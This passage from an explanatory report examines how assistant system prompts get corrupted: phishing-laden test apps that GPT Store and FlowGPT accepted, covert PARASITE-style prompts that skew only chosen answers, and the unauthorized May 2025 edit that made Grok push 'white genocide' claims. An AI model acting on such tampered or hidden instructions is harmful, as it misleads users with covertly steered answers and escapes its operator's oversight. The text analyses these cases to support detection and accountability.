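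The stores' own checks did not look strong. During five months of data collection, 5,462 applications disappeared, but the researchers attribute only 132 of the removals to likely policy breaches. They also built two test applications, a task manager and a note-taker, containing lists of phishing websites. GPT Store and FlowGPT accepted the applications, which the researchers then deleted.

Word lists and toxicity scores would not detect prompts like those in the PARASITE experiments, which look harmless and corrupt only a few chosen answers. The survey therefore provides no evidence about whether anyone has published such a prompt.

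### The unauthorized change to Grok's prompt

An operator can also lose control of its own system prompt. In May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement on X that someone had modified the account's system prompt without authorization early on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this violated its internal policies, but did not name the person responsible.

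xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. These measures suggest that internal controls had failed. Guo and Cai's list of ways to reach a system prompt does not include edits by employees who already have permission to make them.

Outsiders could see the strange replies, but only xAI could know whether anyone had approved the change, so its statement is the only evidence that nobody had. Publishing the prompts lets people examine the text xAI says it uses, but proving that the model receives the same text would take something like the signed hash proposed for resellers.

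Users noticed the change within hours because Grok brought up South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked like ordinary answers, and few people would have had a neutral version to compare them with. The publicly known cases are probably the clumsier ones, and nobody outside the companies involved can count the rest.
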